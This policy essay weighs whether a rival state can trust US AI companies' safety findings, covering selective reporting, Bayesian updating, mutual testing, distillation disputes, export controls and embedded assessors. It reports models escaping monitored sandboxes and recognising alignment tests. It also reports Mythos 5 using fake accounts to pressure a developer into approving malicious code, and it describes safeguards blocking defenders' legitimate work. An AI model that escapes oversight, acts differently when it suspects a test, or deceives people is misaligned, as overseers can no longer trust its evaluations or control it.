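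A company can mislead by choosing which results to publish, even if every number is accurate. Suppose an unsafe model has an even chance of passing each of ten unrelated safety tests. If the company must name three tests in advance, it can report three passes only 12.5% of the time, but if it can run all ten and choose which three to publish, it can do so about 95% of the time.

An evaluation result also depends on which runs the tester counts. In the AISI experiment with the safeguards off, researchers put Mythos 5.2 in simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, and told it to get out. A program monitored its actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, the model got out without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the 45% excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which made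 up 64% of all runs. Including them lowers the figure to about 16%.

Both figures are correct. The 45% better indicates what the model can do once it tries, while the 16% better indicates how often it got out when told to. A company could compare the 16% with the earlier models' 15% to make the increase look very small, even though the two numbers measure different things.

The official could protect herself by agreeing beforehand on the tests and the method of counting, and by asking for every result. She would still depend on the company for the records. At Sverdlovsk, too, outsiders could not correct a selective account while the Soviet government held the list of victims.

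Companies also decide which models outsiders get to test. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. A foreign government can't rule out that Anthropic expected a bad result, although skipping the test doesn't show that it did.

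### Models that notice a test

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model reliably pursues the goals its developers intended. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gives the model a job as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and looks for attempts to sabotage safety research. AISI found that in a test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well in the test because it suspects it is being tested, a rival state's official learns little from the result about how the model behaves elsewhere.

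The 96% does not show that this happened, because a model can raise the possibility of a test, dismiss it and act as it would have anyway. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, in which researchers examine the model's internal workings and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post rightly complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how those choices changed or by how much.

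A model that suspects it is being tested could behave worse as well as better. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

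Järviniemi and colleagues want testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Testers should be more cautious about good behaviour, because Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive people and recognise tests may appear harmless until it is deployed, and that more capable models will probably hide this better.

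Even testers with close access can disagree about why a model behaved well. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI differ over whether this reflects better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. An official in Beijing would have even less evidence for deciding between those explanations.

Testers can make their simulations more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or odd responses from software tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and when its own staff use them. Records of ordinary work are better evidence of how a model normally behaves, but they contain so much confidential material that a company would hesitate to show them to anyone,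 especially a rival state.

Findings from alignment evaluations matter most to an official who fears an accident. If she fears instead that the American government will order an attack, a model's behaviour in these evaluations is much less relevant than what it can do.

### Stronger models in reserve

A test can show that one model lacks an ability, but it can't show that the company has nothing more capable. To judge that, an official in the rival state needs a fairly complete account of the company's work.

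Anthropic has published part of such an account. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. Anthropic plans to have figures like these verified by embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company.

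The computing figures would probably help a rival state most, because a company needs a great many chips to train a powerful model in secret. The rival could estimate the size of the company's data centres and check whether the declared uses add up to that total, as chemical inspectors look for missing tons of chemicals. But a gap would not show what the chips had been used for. A company can also make an existing model much more capable with less computing power than it would need to train a new one from scratch.

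### How far a finding should change an official's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change someone's belief in a claim. It compares how likely the report would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose the official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is safe. She expects the company to report a safe model as safe 95% of the time, since a test sometimes raises a false alarm. She also thinks the company would clear an unsafe model 70% of the time. If the company reports that the model is safe, her belief that it really is safe should become

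(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58, or 58%.

The report has barely changed her estimate. If an independent tester would clear an unsafe model only 20% of the time, the same calculation puts the probability that the model is safe at about 83%. The tester is no better than the company at recognising a safe model, so the difference comes entirely from its greater willingness to fail an unsafe one.

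The figures are illustrative, but they show why honesty is not enough. A perfectly honest company could still clear 70% of unsafe models if its testers stopped too early or its models behaved well whenever they noticed they were being tested.

A more suspicious official is harder to convince. If she starts with only a 20% belief that the model is safe, the company's report alone raises it to about 25%, and the independent tester's report alone raises it to about 54%. More testers help if they make different mistakes. If she starts at 50%, two independent testers who both clear the model would raise her belief to about 96%. But if an unsafe model could pass both testers' tests by recognising them, the second report would add almost nothing.

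Admissions of danger are often more convincing, because they usually hurt the company that makes them. Suppose the official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the company would admit a real danger 60% of the time. If it would raise a false alarm about a safe model only 5% of the time, an admission increases her estimate to about 92%. If the company likes the publicity from warnings and would raise a false alarm 40% of the time, an admission increases her estimate only to 60%.

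She learns less from silence. Hearing nothing lowers her belief in the danger from 50% to about 30% if the false alarm rate is 5%, but only to 40% if the rate is 40%.

Outsiders can sometimes check a company's admission, whatever its motives for making it. If foreign experts watch a model break into a practice power grid, they don't need to ask how hard the testers tried or which other models the company has. Hugging Face's own records of the July break-in provided a similar check on OpenAI's account of it.

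Admitting dangers may not reassure a rival at the time, but a record of doing so can make a company's later reassurances more believable. Suppose the official has seen the company publish several embarrassing results and now thinks it would clear an unsafe model only 40% of the time, instead of 70%. A clean result would then raise her confidence that the model is safe from 50% to about 70%, rather than to 58%. This is probably the most realistic way for a company to build trust through its findings, but it takes years, and being caught concealing a result even once could undo it.

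### Tests by a competitor

A competitor has a commercial reason to look for faults, so its approval should count for more than a company's approval of its own models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Each relaxed some safeguards so that the other could test the underlying models.

Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own Claude models did. It also found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as the Claude models or better. Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3, which makes that result more believable than if OpenAI had reported it. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more and got more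 wrong. Using the same test made the results comparable, but readers still had to judge whether declining to answer was better than risking a wrong answer.

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revealed that the two companies discussed a legally binding version of their mutual testing early in 2026. A Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives some of the terms. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models through the interface that paying developers use. Neither would have had access to unreleased models, and both promised not to keep the other's data.

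The companies dropped the plan at the contract stage, and the reasons are unknown. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors, suggests that they may have worried about distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. This is not a very good explanation, since the plan covered only models already on sale. The article also suggests that they may have worried about legal liability. If a company released a model after a competitor had warned it in writing of a danger, anyone the model harmed could use the warning in court. That seems more likely, and it means that inviting a test can hurt a company even if the tester keeps every secret.

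A rival state would have learned little from the plan about stronger models held in reserve. Beijing might also doubt that two American companies were independent of each other, since both would suffer if foreign customers came to see American AI as dangerous. It might have the same doubt about the industry body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing in September 2026. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces that idea to an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted an American-led body similar to the one that regulates American stockbrokers.

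That same month, Elon Musk proposed that leading AI companies test each other's models before release. According to 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺”* (2026), he wanted to extend this worldwide soon and considered Chinese participation essential. If DeepSeek and Anthropic tested each other's models, both governments would have more reason to believe the results. DeepSeek would be unlikely to hide a flaw in Claude to protect America's reputation, although it might exaggerate one.

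### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Companies choose different tests, so a foreign government has trouble comparing their results. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers all compare their models by one measure, perplexity, and he published OpenAI's own record as a first step (Pachocki, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The developer takes text the model has never seen and records the probability, *p*, that the model gives to each word or part of a word that actually comes next. The average of −ln *p* is called the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right word a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower.

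*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises the proposal. Under it, each company could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's loss record in reply on 4 December.

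A loss record could show a rival state how fast a company's models are improving, including unreleased ones, and whether progress has been gradual or sudden. The tester measures loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The model has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so there is less reason to worry that it will behave well only because it is being tested.

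A low loss only partly indicates what the finished model can do, because after pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes from Kaplan's figures that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A government that relied on loss would have seen almost no difference between the two models. Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

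The two companies' figures are not comparable either, because each company measures loss on its own private code. If one company's code is more repetitive, its models will predict it more easily and look better than they are. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. For example, a developer could make its models look weaker by picking harder text.

Companies could solve the comparison problem by using the same text. But if the text were public, it could end up in the training data and inflate a model's score. A person or body that rival states trust would therefore have to keep the text secret and run the measurement.

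Pachocki says that publishing the record gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for accepting a real disadvantage. But publishing the record puts OpenAI at a disadvantage only if the figures are true. An insincere company could mislead its competitors with false figures, so the record is weak as a costly signal. It is better evidence that two American rivals can persuade each other to disclose information, since Anthropic responded with its own record within two weeks.

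### Sharing results without sharing secrets

A company that shares too much could help a rival build a stronger model. Weights and training methods are the obvious danger, but a large collection of a model's answers can also be enough to distill it. Sharing working prompts and unfixed flaws would instead help people misuse an existing model.

A company can usually publish a score, the number of attempts, a general description of the test and the model's hash without much risk. Even a score can reveal something, because other laboratories that learn a model has found a new kind of attack will know there is something to look for. The larger problem is that an official often needs the details a company most wants to withhold, such as the exact prompts and full transcripts, to check the result.

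Companies could share only their evaluation results. This leaks the least information and is easy to arrange. AISI's findings were in the Chinese press by the next morning without anyone negotiating an exchange. Sharing results works reasonably well for admitting that a model is dangerous and for making rough comparisons over time. It does little to reassure a rival state's officials, because they have to take the tester's word for almost everything.

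Joint tests, such as the private sessions that the 2024 data-exchange proposal suggested, would tell a rival state much more. If Chinese experts chose the prompts themselves, they would know how thorough the testing was and would see every result. They would still have to check which model they were testing, and they would learn nothing about models the hosts held back. The hosts would risk distillation, in which the visitors use the answers to train their own model, though they could limit the number of questions and forbid the visitors to keep the answers, as OpenAI and Anthropic planned to do. The visitors would risk revealing how much they know, for example by asking a good question about making a nerve agent. Joint tests therefore suit dangers that both sides already understand and models that are already public.

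A third party could look at the secret details and report only a conclusion. This arrangement uses the same principle as managed access, and it is the only one of these arrangements that could cover unreleased models without showing them to a rival. It also depends more than the others on trust in a single body. AISI has the skills, but it belongs to the government of Britain, a close American ally, and Anthropic has already shown that a company can bypass it.

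A panel with members from both countries would be more convincing to both, but the American company would have to worry about what information the Chinese members took home. Each country could instead choose its own testers and agree with the other on the test, the number of attempts and how to count the results. The Americans would test American models, the Chinese would test Chinese ones, and both teams would test a few public models to check that their results matched. Matching results would show that both teams could run the test properly, but not that either had reported honestly on its own country's models.

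## Commercial conflicts of interest

AI companies make their money from the models they test, so a foreign government has reason to ask what a company gains by calling a model safe or dangerous. A company might play down a danger to protect its sales, or exaggerate it to advertise how powerful its model is. It might favour safety rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, or use security warnings to persuade its own government to restrict foreign competitors. The evidence that companies lobby against foreign competitors is much stronger than the evidence that they misreport dangers.

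### Playing down danger

A company that reports a serious flaw can lose customers, attract lawsuits and have to delay a profitable release. It can avoid much of this, without lying, by delaying the report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*, reports that the chief executive of Hugging Face complained to the Council about this kind of delay. Delangue said his company was the first to disclose a cyberattack by autonomous agents, although similar incidents had happened inside frontier laboratories months earlier. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents took part in the May incident at RubyGems.

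The delay does not prove a commercial motive. OpenAI may not have known at first that its agents were responsible, or may have wanted to finish investigating. Whatever the reason, a rival government that relied on companies for early warnings would have learned of the danger late.

A company can also play down danger by choosing who speaks for it. When Yann LeCun told the Council in 2024 that current AI posed little new threat, his opinion suited Meta, which was giving its models away and wanted governments not to restrict such models. He may well have believed what he said, but a company whose employees hold different sincere opinions can send abroad the person whose opinion is best for business.

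Developers of open models, which anyone can download, have a further reason to keep quiet. If a developer discovers, a month after publishing a model's weights, that the model is unusually good at helping people make a nerve agent, it cannot recall the copies. A public announcement would hurt the developer's reputation and alert criminals to the model, so a responsible developer might stay silent for safety and a greedy one for profit. A confidential warning to governments would make more sense, but the developer would have to trust those governments.

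### Advertising power

When a company warns that its model is dangerous, it also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. In a letter of June 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of copying from its Claude models. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Anthropic argued that such copying would help China match the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model sooner. In giving this security warning, Anthropic also implied that its models were worth copying.

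Exaggeration is more harmful between states than in an ordinary market. An inflated claim about a model may lead a bank to waste money on a subscription, but it may lead a defence ministry to conclude that its rival has acquired a new weapon. Fear of falling behind is one reason a state might attack early.

There is little evidence that the companies have invented or greatly inflated dangers. The UN's scientific panel examined the Hugging Face break-in, and the victim had its own records. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos from the public, although the restriction also brought publicity. Delangue's criticism was more about presentation: he told the Council that human-like descriptions of AI and images from science fiction increase public fear, which leads to poor decisions. He also has a commercial interest, because frightened governments might restrict the open models his company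 hosts.

### Open and closed models at the Security Council

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, which run on computers the companies control. At the September 2026 Council meeting, their chief executives asked for common tests, ways to verify commitments and shared incident reports. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet such demands.

A uniform rule can favour large companies because the cost of testing does not rise in proportion to sales. Suppose a licence required tests and audits costing $15 million a year. The Chinese developer Moonshot passed $300 million in annualised revenue in mid-June 2026, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). This would cost Moonshot about 5% of that revenue, but a company earning $30 billion would spend 0.05%.

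Some rules would exclude open models no matter how much their developers spent on compliance. A company that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse, block a customer, or quickly repair a safeguard. The developer of an open model cannot do any of this for a copy on someone else's computer. A rule requiring all developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model would therefore, in effect, ban open models.

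Companies' commercial interest in the rules does not make the rules wrong. The strongest models most need testing, and large companies build them. Stanciuc reports that Yoshua Bengio, who was there as a scientist with no model to sell, also asked the Council for licensing of frontier AI. A government could reduce the advantage to large companies by applying the rules only to models above a certain level of capability, or by paying for the tests itself.

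Delangue answered the closed companies by describing his team's response to the July attack. The team tried to use closed frontier models for defense, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then used an Nvidia version of GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Delangue told the Council that "asymmetry of powerful AI" was a greater risk than powerful AI itself. He meant that attackers may have better AI than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries may have far more of it than everyone else.

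His example is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence that open models make the world safer overall, since a model that doesn't refuse defenders won't refuse attackers either. Closed companies could solve much of his problem by approving trusted security teams in advance. That would help Hugging Face, but a hospital in a country on poor terms with the US government might still not get approval.

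Open models are also easier for a rival's experts to test, but those experts may not learn that a model is dangerous until everyone has it.

An episode two months earlier gave Chinese officials some reason to suspect the motives of companies with closed models. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open model that performed almost as well as leading American models at a much lower cost. IT之家's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026) describes the response of Dean Ball, a strategy executive at OpenAI who had previously advised President Trump on AI. Ball guessed that the administration would eventually see the benefit of creating a lot of regulatory risk around using Chinese open models. Most American companies might then avoid them, even without a ban.

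Critics called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to write rules that benefit it. David Sacks, who co-chaired the president's council of technology advisers, called it completely unacceptable to use regulatory uncertainty as a weapon. Ball replied that he had made a prediction, not a recommendation, and that he supported open models until AI became too dangerous for them. His posts do not show that OpenAI asked for such a policy. But he had also complained that open models reduce investment in AI, and a foreign official could reasonably wonder whether his employer cared more about the danger or the investment.

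### What Chinese companies gain from openness

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to praise open models. They entered many foreign markets after American competitors, and customers who can inspect a model and run it themselves have less need to trust a Chinese supplier. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's corporate business, told reporters the company had been committed to open models since its earlier K2 model and would remain so. He also said the number of paying users abroad had grown by 400%. People familiar with the market told a newspaper that Moonshot might list in Hong Kong within six months, at a valuation of more than $30 billion.

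Huang was more moderate about openness than the diplomats. He described open and closed models as products for different customers, since some companies want to adapt a model and others want a reliable service. He also didn't want people to think of open Chinese models as cheap. One outside estimate put K3's cost at about $0.94 a task, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Chinese government also benefits when Chinese companies release open models, because these offer developing countries an alternative to dependence on a few American companies. A Chinese executive who defended open models at a security forum would therefore be promoting both his products and his government's diplomacy. He might still be right that open models spread the benefits of AI more widely.

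### Accusations of copying

American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that companies commonly and legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objected that these developers had broken its terms of service and evaded its ban on customers in China.

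Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba was larger, citing more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary programmer might easily reach. Anthropic therefore has to show that the accounts were coordinated and that Alibaba was behind them. It holds the records that would show this, but could not publish them in full without showing other copiers how to avoid detection.

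Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged in July that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5 and used its answers in Kimi K3. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives Fable 5's release date as 9 June. K3 appeared about five weeks later. That was probably enough time to collect many answers and use them in the last stages of training, but probably not enough to build a model of K3's size around them.

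Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers noted the lack of evidence for the White House accusation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Days before the accusation, Ball, an OpenAI executive, had conceded that distillation could not explain K3's performance. This concession deserves some weight because OpenAI had been accusing Chinese companies of copying since 2025.

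The American government repeated the charge in more detail in September. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in a joint advisory. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes the agencies' judgement that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Z.ai had made the model that Hugging Face used to defend itself, and Delangue praised that defence to the Security Council 15 days later.

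The accused companies have said little. Huang denied in July that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its new architecture. But a model with a new architecture can still have been trained on some of Claude's answers, and his denial, as 李 reported it, did not clearly rule that out. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. None of the four companies in the September advisory immediately answered a request for comment.

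China's Ministry of Commerce replied for them in a statement of 27 July, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026, translated by CSET), dismissing the charges as baseless. It argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones to be copies, and said, without giving examples, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September it called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures against any sanctions (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

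Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic in the state newspaper Global Times of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The phrase describes a country or company that gets ahead by some method and then stops others from using it.

American companies are probably right that Chinese users have extracted answers from their models on a large scale, since they can see the traffic on their own systems and several report it. Google, for example, disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at making Gemini reveal its reasoning, according to TechInformed. It is much less clear how much of the quality of Chinese models comes from copying. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ignored this distinction in September when he said that the Chinese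 "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

### Sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information to detect copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). An anonymous source told Bloomberg that American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs AI companies billions of dollars in profit a year.

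The companies are entitled to protect their products, and copied models may lack the original safeguards. But the arrangement makes the Forum a poor intermediary with China, even though a founder of the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has led the Forum. A Chinese developer invited by the Forum to discuss safety would now have to consider that the Forum's members were sharing information about Chinese customers.

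The dispute also makes joint testing harder, because thorough testing by Chinese experts would look much like distillation to an American company. A neutral examiner could check a sample of the suspicious accounts in confidence. Chinese companies would then have less excuse to dismiss the charge, and Anthropic would not have to publish its detection methods.

### Chip export controls

The United States restricts exports to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train AI models. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported these controls. In its February post, the company argued that distillation by Chinese firms strengthened the case for the controls, because distillation on such a scale takes a lot of computing power.

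This argument is only partly convincing. A company that copies a model does need chips to train on the answers it collects, but distillation is attractive because it usually takes far less computing than building the original model. If Chinese companies can use distillation to make up for a shortage of chips, the chip controls are less effective than their supporters hope. Anthropic could reasonably answer that the controls and action against copying are each weak without the other.

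In the June letter, Anthropic went further, complaining that Chinese laboratories were harvesting American capabilities without paying for the research and urging the Trump administration to do more to stop them. Fortune (2026) connected the dispute to Anthropic's stock-market listing, since investors want to know whether a frontier AI company can defend its lead. The magazine also reported that the allegations could help a bill in Congress that would restrict foreign access to American technology through cloud computing for uses that could pose a serious risk to national security.

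This is the clearest case of a company's commercial interest shaping what it says about a rival state. Anthropic told American politicians that Chinese copying endangered national security, and asked for measures that would also hold back its competitors. The company's leaders may sincerely think that China should not have the strongest AI, and they supported export controls well before this dispute. But their sincerity would do little to persuade a Chinese official, because any reassuring test result Anthropic offered her would come from a company that wants her country to have fewer chips.

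Chinese companies have the opposite interest because they need more chips. Roytburg reports that looser controls were among Xi Jinping's main requests when he visited Washington in September. Export controls also discourage Chinese developers from admitting that they have found a dangerous ability in a model, since the admission would give Washington an argument for keeping the controls.

### Who pays for the meetings

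Corporate money can also affect the meetings at which states discuss AI. For example, Puscas's study of confidence-building measures came from the UN disarmament research institute, a body that looks neutral. The institute's AI work receives funding from nine governments (Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom) and one company, Microsoft, which sells AI products and is a founder of the Frontier Model Forum.

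A sponsor can have more influence by choosing which subjects to fund than by changing researchers' conclusions, which it rarely needs to do. For instance, an institute that hoped to keep a company's support might study voluntary measures before mandatory ones, or invite the company's staff but not its critics to a workshop.

There is no sign that this happened in Puscas's case. She reported that some states did not want voluntary measures to replace binding rules, a point that a company afraid of regulation is unlikely to want to emphasise. She consulted governments in the workshop and survey behind the study. The institute names its sponsors on the second page and states that the views are the author's alone, but it doesn't list the amounts, so a reader can't tell whether Microsoft's share was trivial or large.

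The government money might bother Beijing more, because most of the nine governments are American allies and neither the United States nor China is among them. OpenAI's 2023 workshop had a clearer conflict of interest, because the company helped host a discussion of its own possible role. The scientists behind the International Dialogues on AI Safety avoid the problem by taking no money from corporate laboratories, which is the safest policy for a convenor but leaves fewer potential donors.

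### When an interested company is believable

Companies can tell the truth despite their commercial interests, and they sometimes disclose things that hurt them. OpenAI's admission about the July break-in is one example. Hugging Face also admitted that attackers had got into its systems, which is awkward for a business that stores other people's models. Such admissions deserve more trust than boasts, for the same reason that the suspicious official in the Bayes example gave more weight to an admission than to a clean result.

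Agreement between companies with opposing interests is also informative. Delangue, whose company hosts open models, and Altman, whose company sells closed ones, disagree about who should control powerful AI, but both told the Council that the world needs better reporting of AI incidents. A foreign government can therefore be fairly confident that the idea is not just meant to benefit one of their companies. It should be more careful when a proposal benefits all the companies, as limits on Chinese competitors benefit the American ones.

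### Embedded assessors

The most serious attempt to address these conflicts is to let outsiders work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

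OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It agreed on a scope of work with each of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners work for a regulator that can demand documents and order changes, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential. This makes METR much more useful to a foreign government.

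The effect of a company's right to redact depends on what it removes. Suppose METR writes that a model broke into a practice power grid in three of 40 attempts and describes the method. If Anthropic deletes the method, criminals learn less and a foreign official still learns how capable the model is, but if it deletes "three of 40", the official learns almost nothing. Either deletion would remove only a few words, so calling redactions "narrow" guarantees little by itself. It would help if every report stated how many passages the company had removed and what kind of information they contained.

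A delay can be as damaging as a redaction, because readers can learn little about a new model from a finding about an old one. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. At that pace, a report held back for two months might describe a model the company had already replaced. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor that hopes to keep its access may find it hard to refuse. A maximum delay, agreed before anyone knew the results, would be fairer to both the company and the assessor.

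The limits on what each assessor examines at OpenAI are probably more serious. An assessor that examines how the company monitors its agents may never see a worrying result from a weapons test. Having four assessors gives OpenAI more chances to catch a mistake, but only if their assignments overlap or together cover the important risks. METR works with both companies, which should make comparisons easier, but any weakness in its methods could affect both sets of findings.

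The assessors also depend on the companies they assess. Either company could decline to renew an agreement after a harsh report, but it would then have to explain why, which would be embarrassing after announcing the arrangements so publicly. The invitations are therefore some evidence that the companies don't have a great deal to hide, since a company that did would be taking a risk by letting METR in. The agreements are too new for anyone to know how the companies will react to a damaging report.

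Embedded assessors are most useful against false statements about models and safeguards, because they can check whether a model is as safe as a company claims, or as powerful as its warnings suggest. They can do little about lobbying, because an accurate test result does not help a foreign government judge whether the company's case for export controls is sound. All the assessors are also American or British. Beijing would have more confidence in one it had helped to choose, but Anthropic would be unlikely to give such an assessor free access to its offices after accusing four Chinese developers of copying Claude.

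## Dependence on home governments and legal limits

A company with no commercial reason to mislead anyone still has to deal with its own government, which can buy its models, regulate them and punish the company. The American government did all three to Anthropic in 2026. Chinese developers face similar pressure and have fewer ways to resist it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was a trusted military supplier before its dispute with the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company had received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations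 and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either label it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies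 that it is essential.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, yet the next day one of his under-secretaries was still sending Amodei draft contract language and telling him "we are very close here". Anthropic's lawyer later told a court that the government typically reserves this designation for companies from countries it sees as adversaries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

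Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism of the government. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the first law, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a military system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

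Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. This law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its use, and the majority held that it applies even if that person has no bad motive. Anthropic said it could not switch off a model that the Pentagon was already running. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

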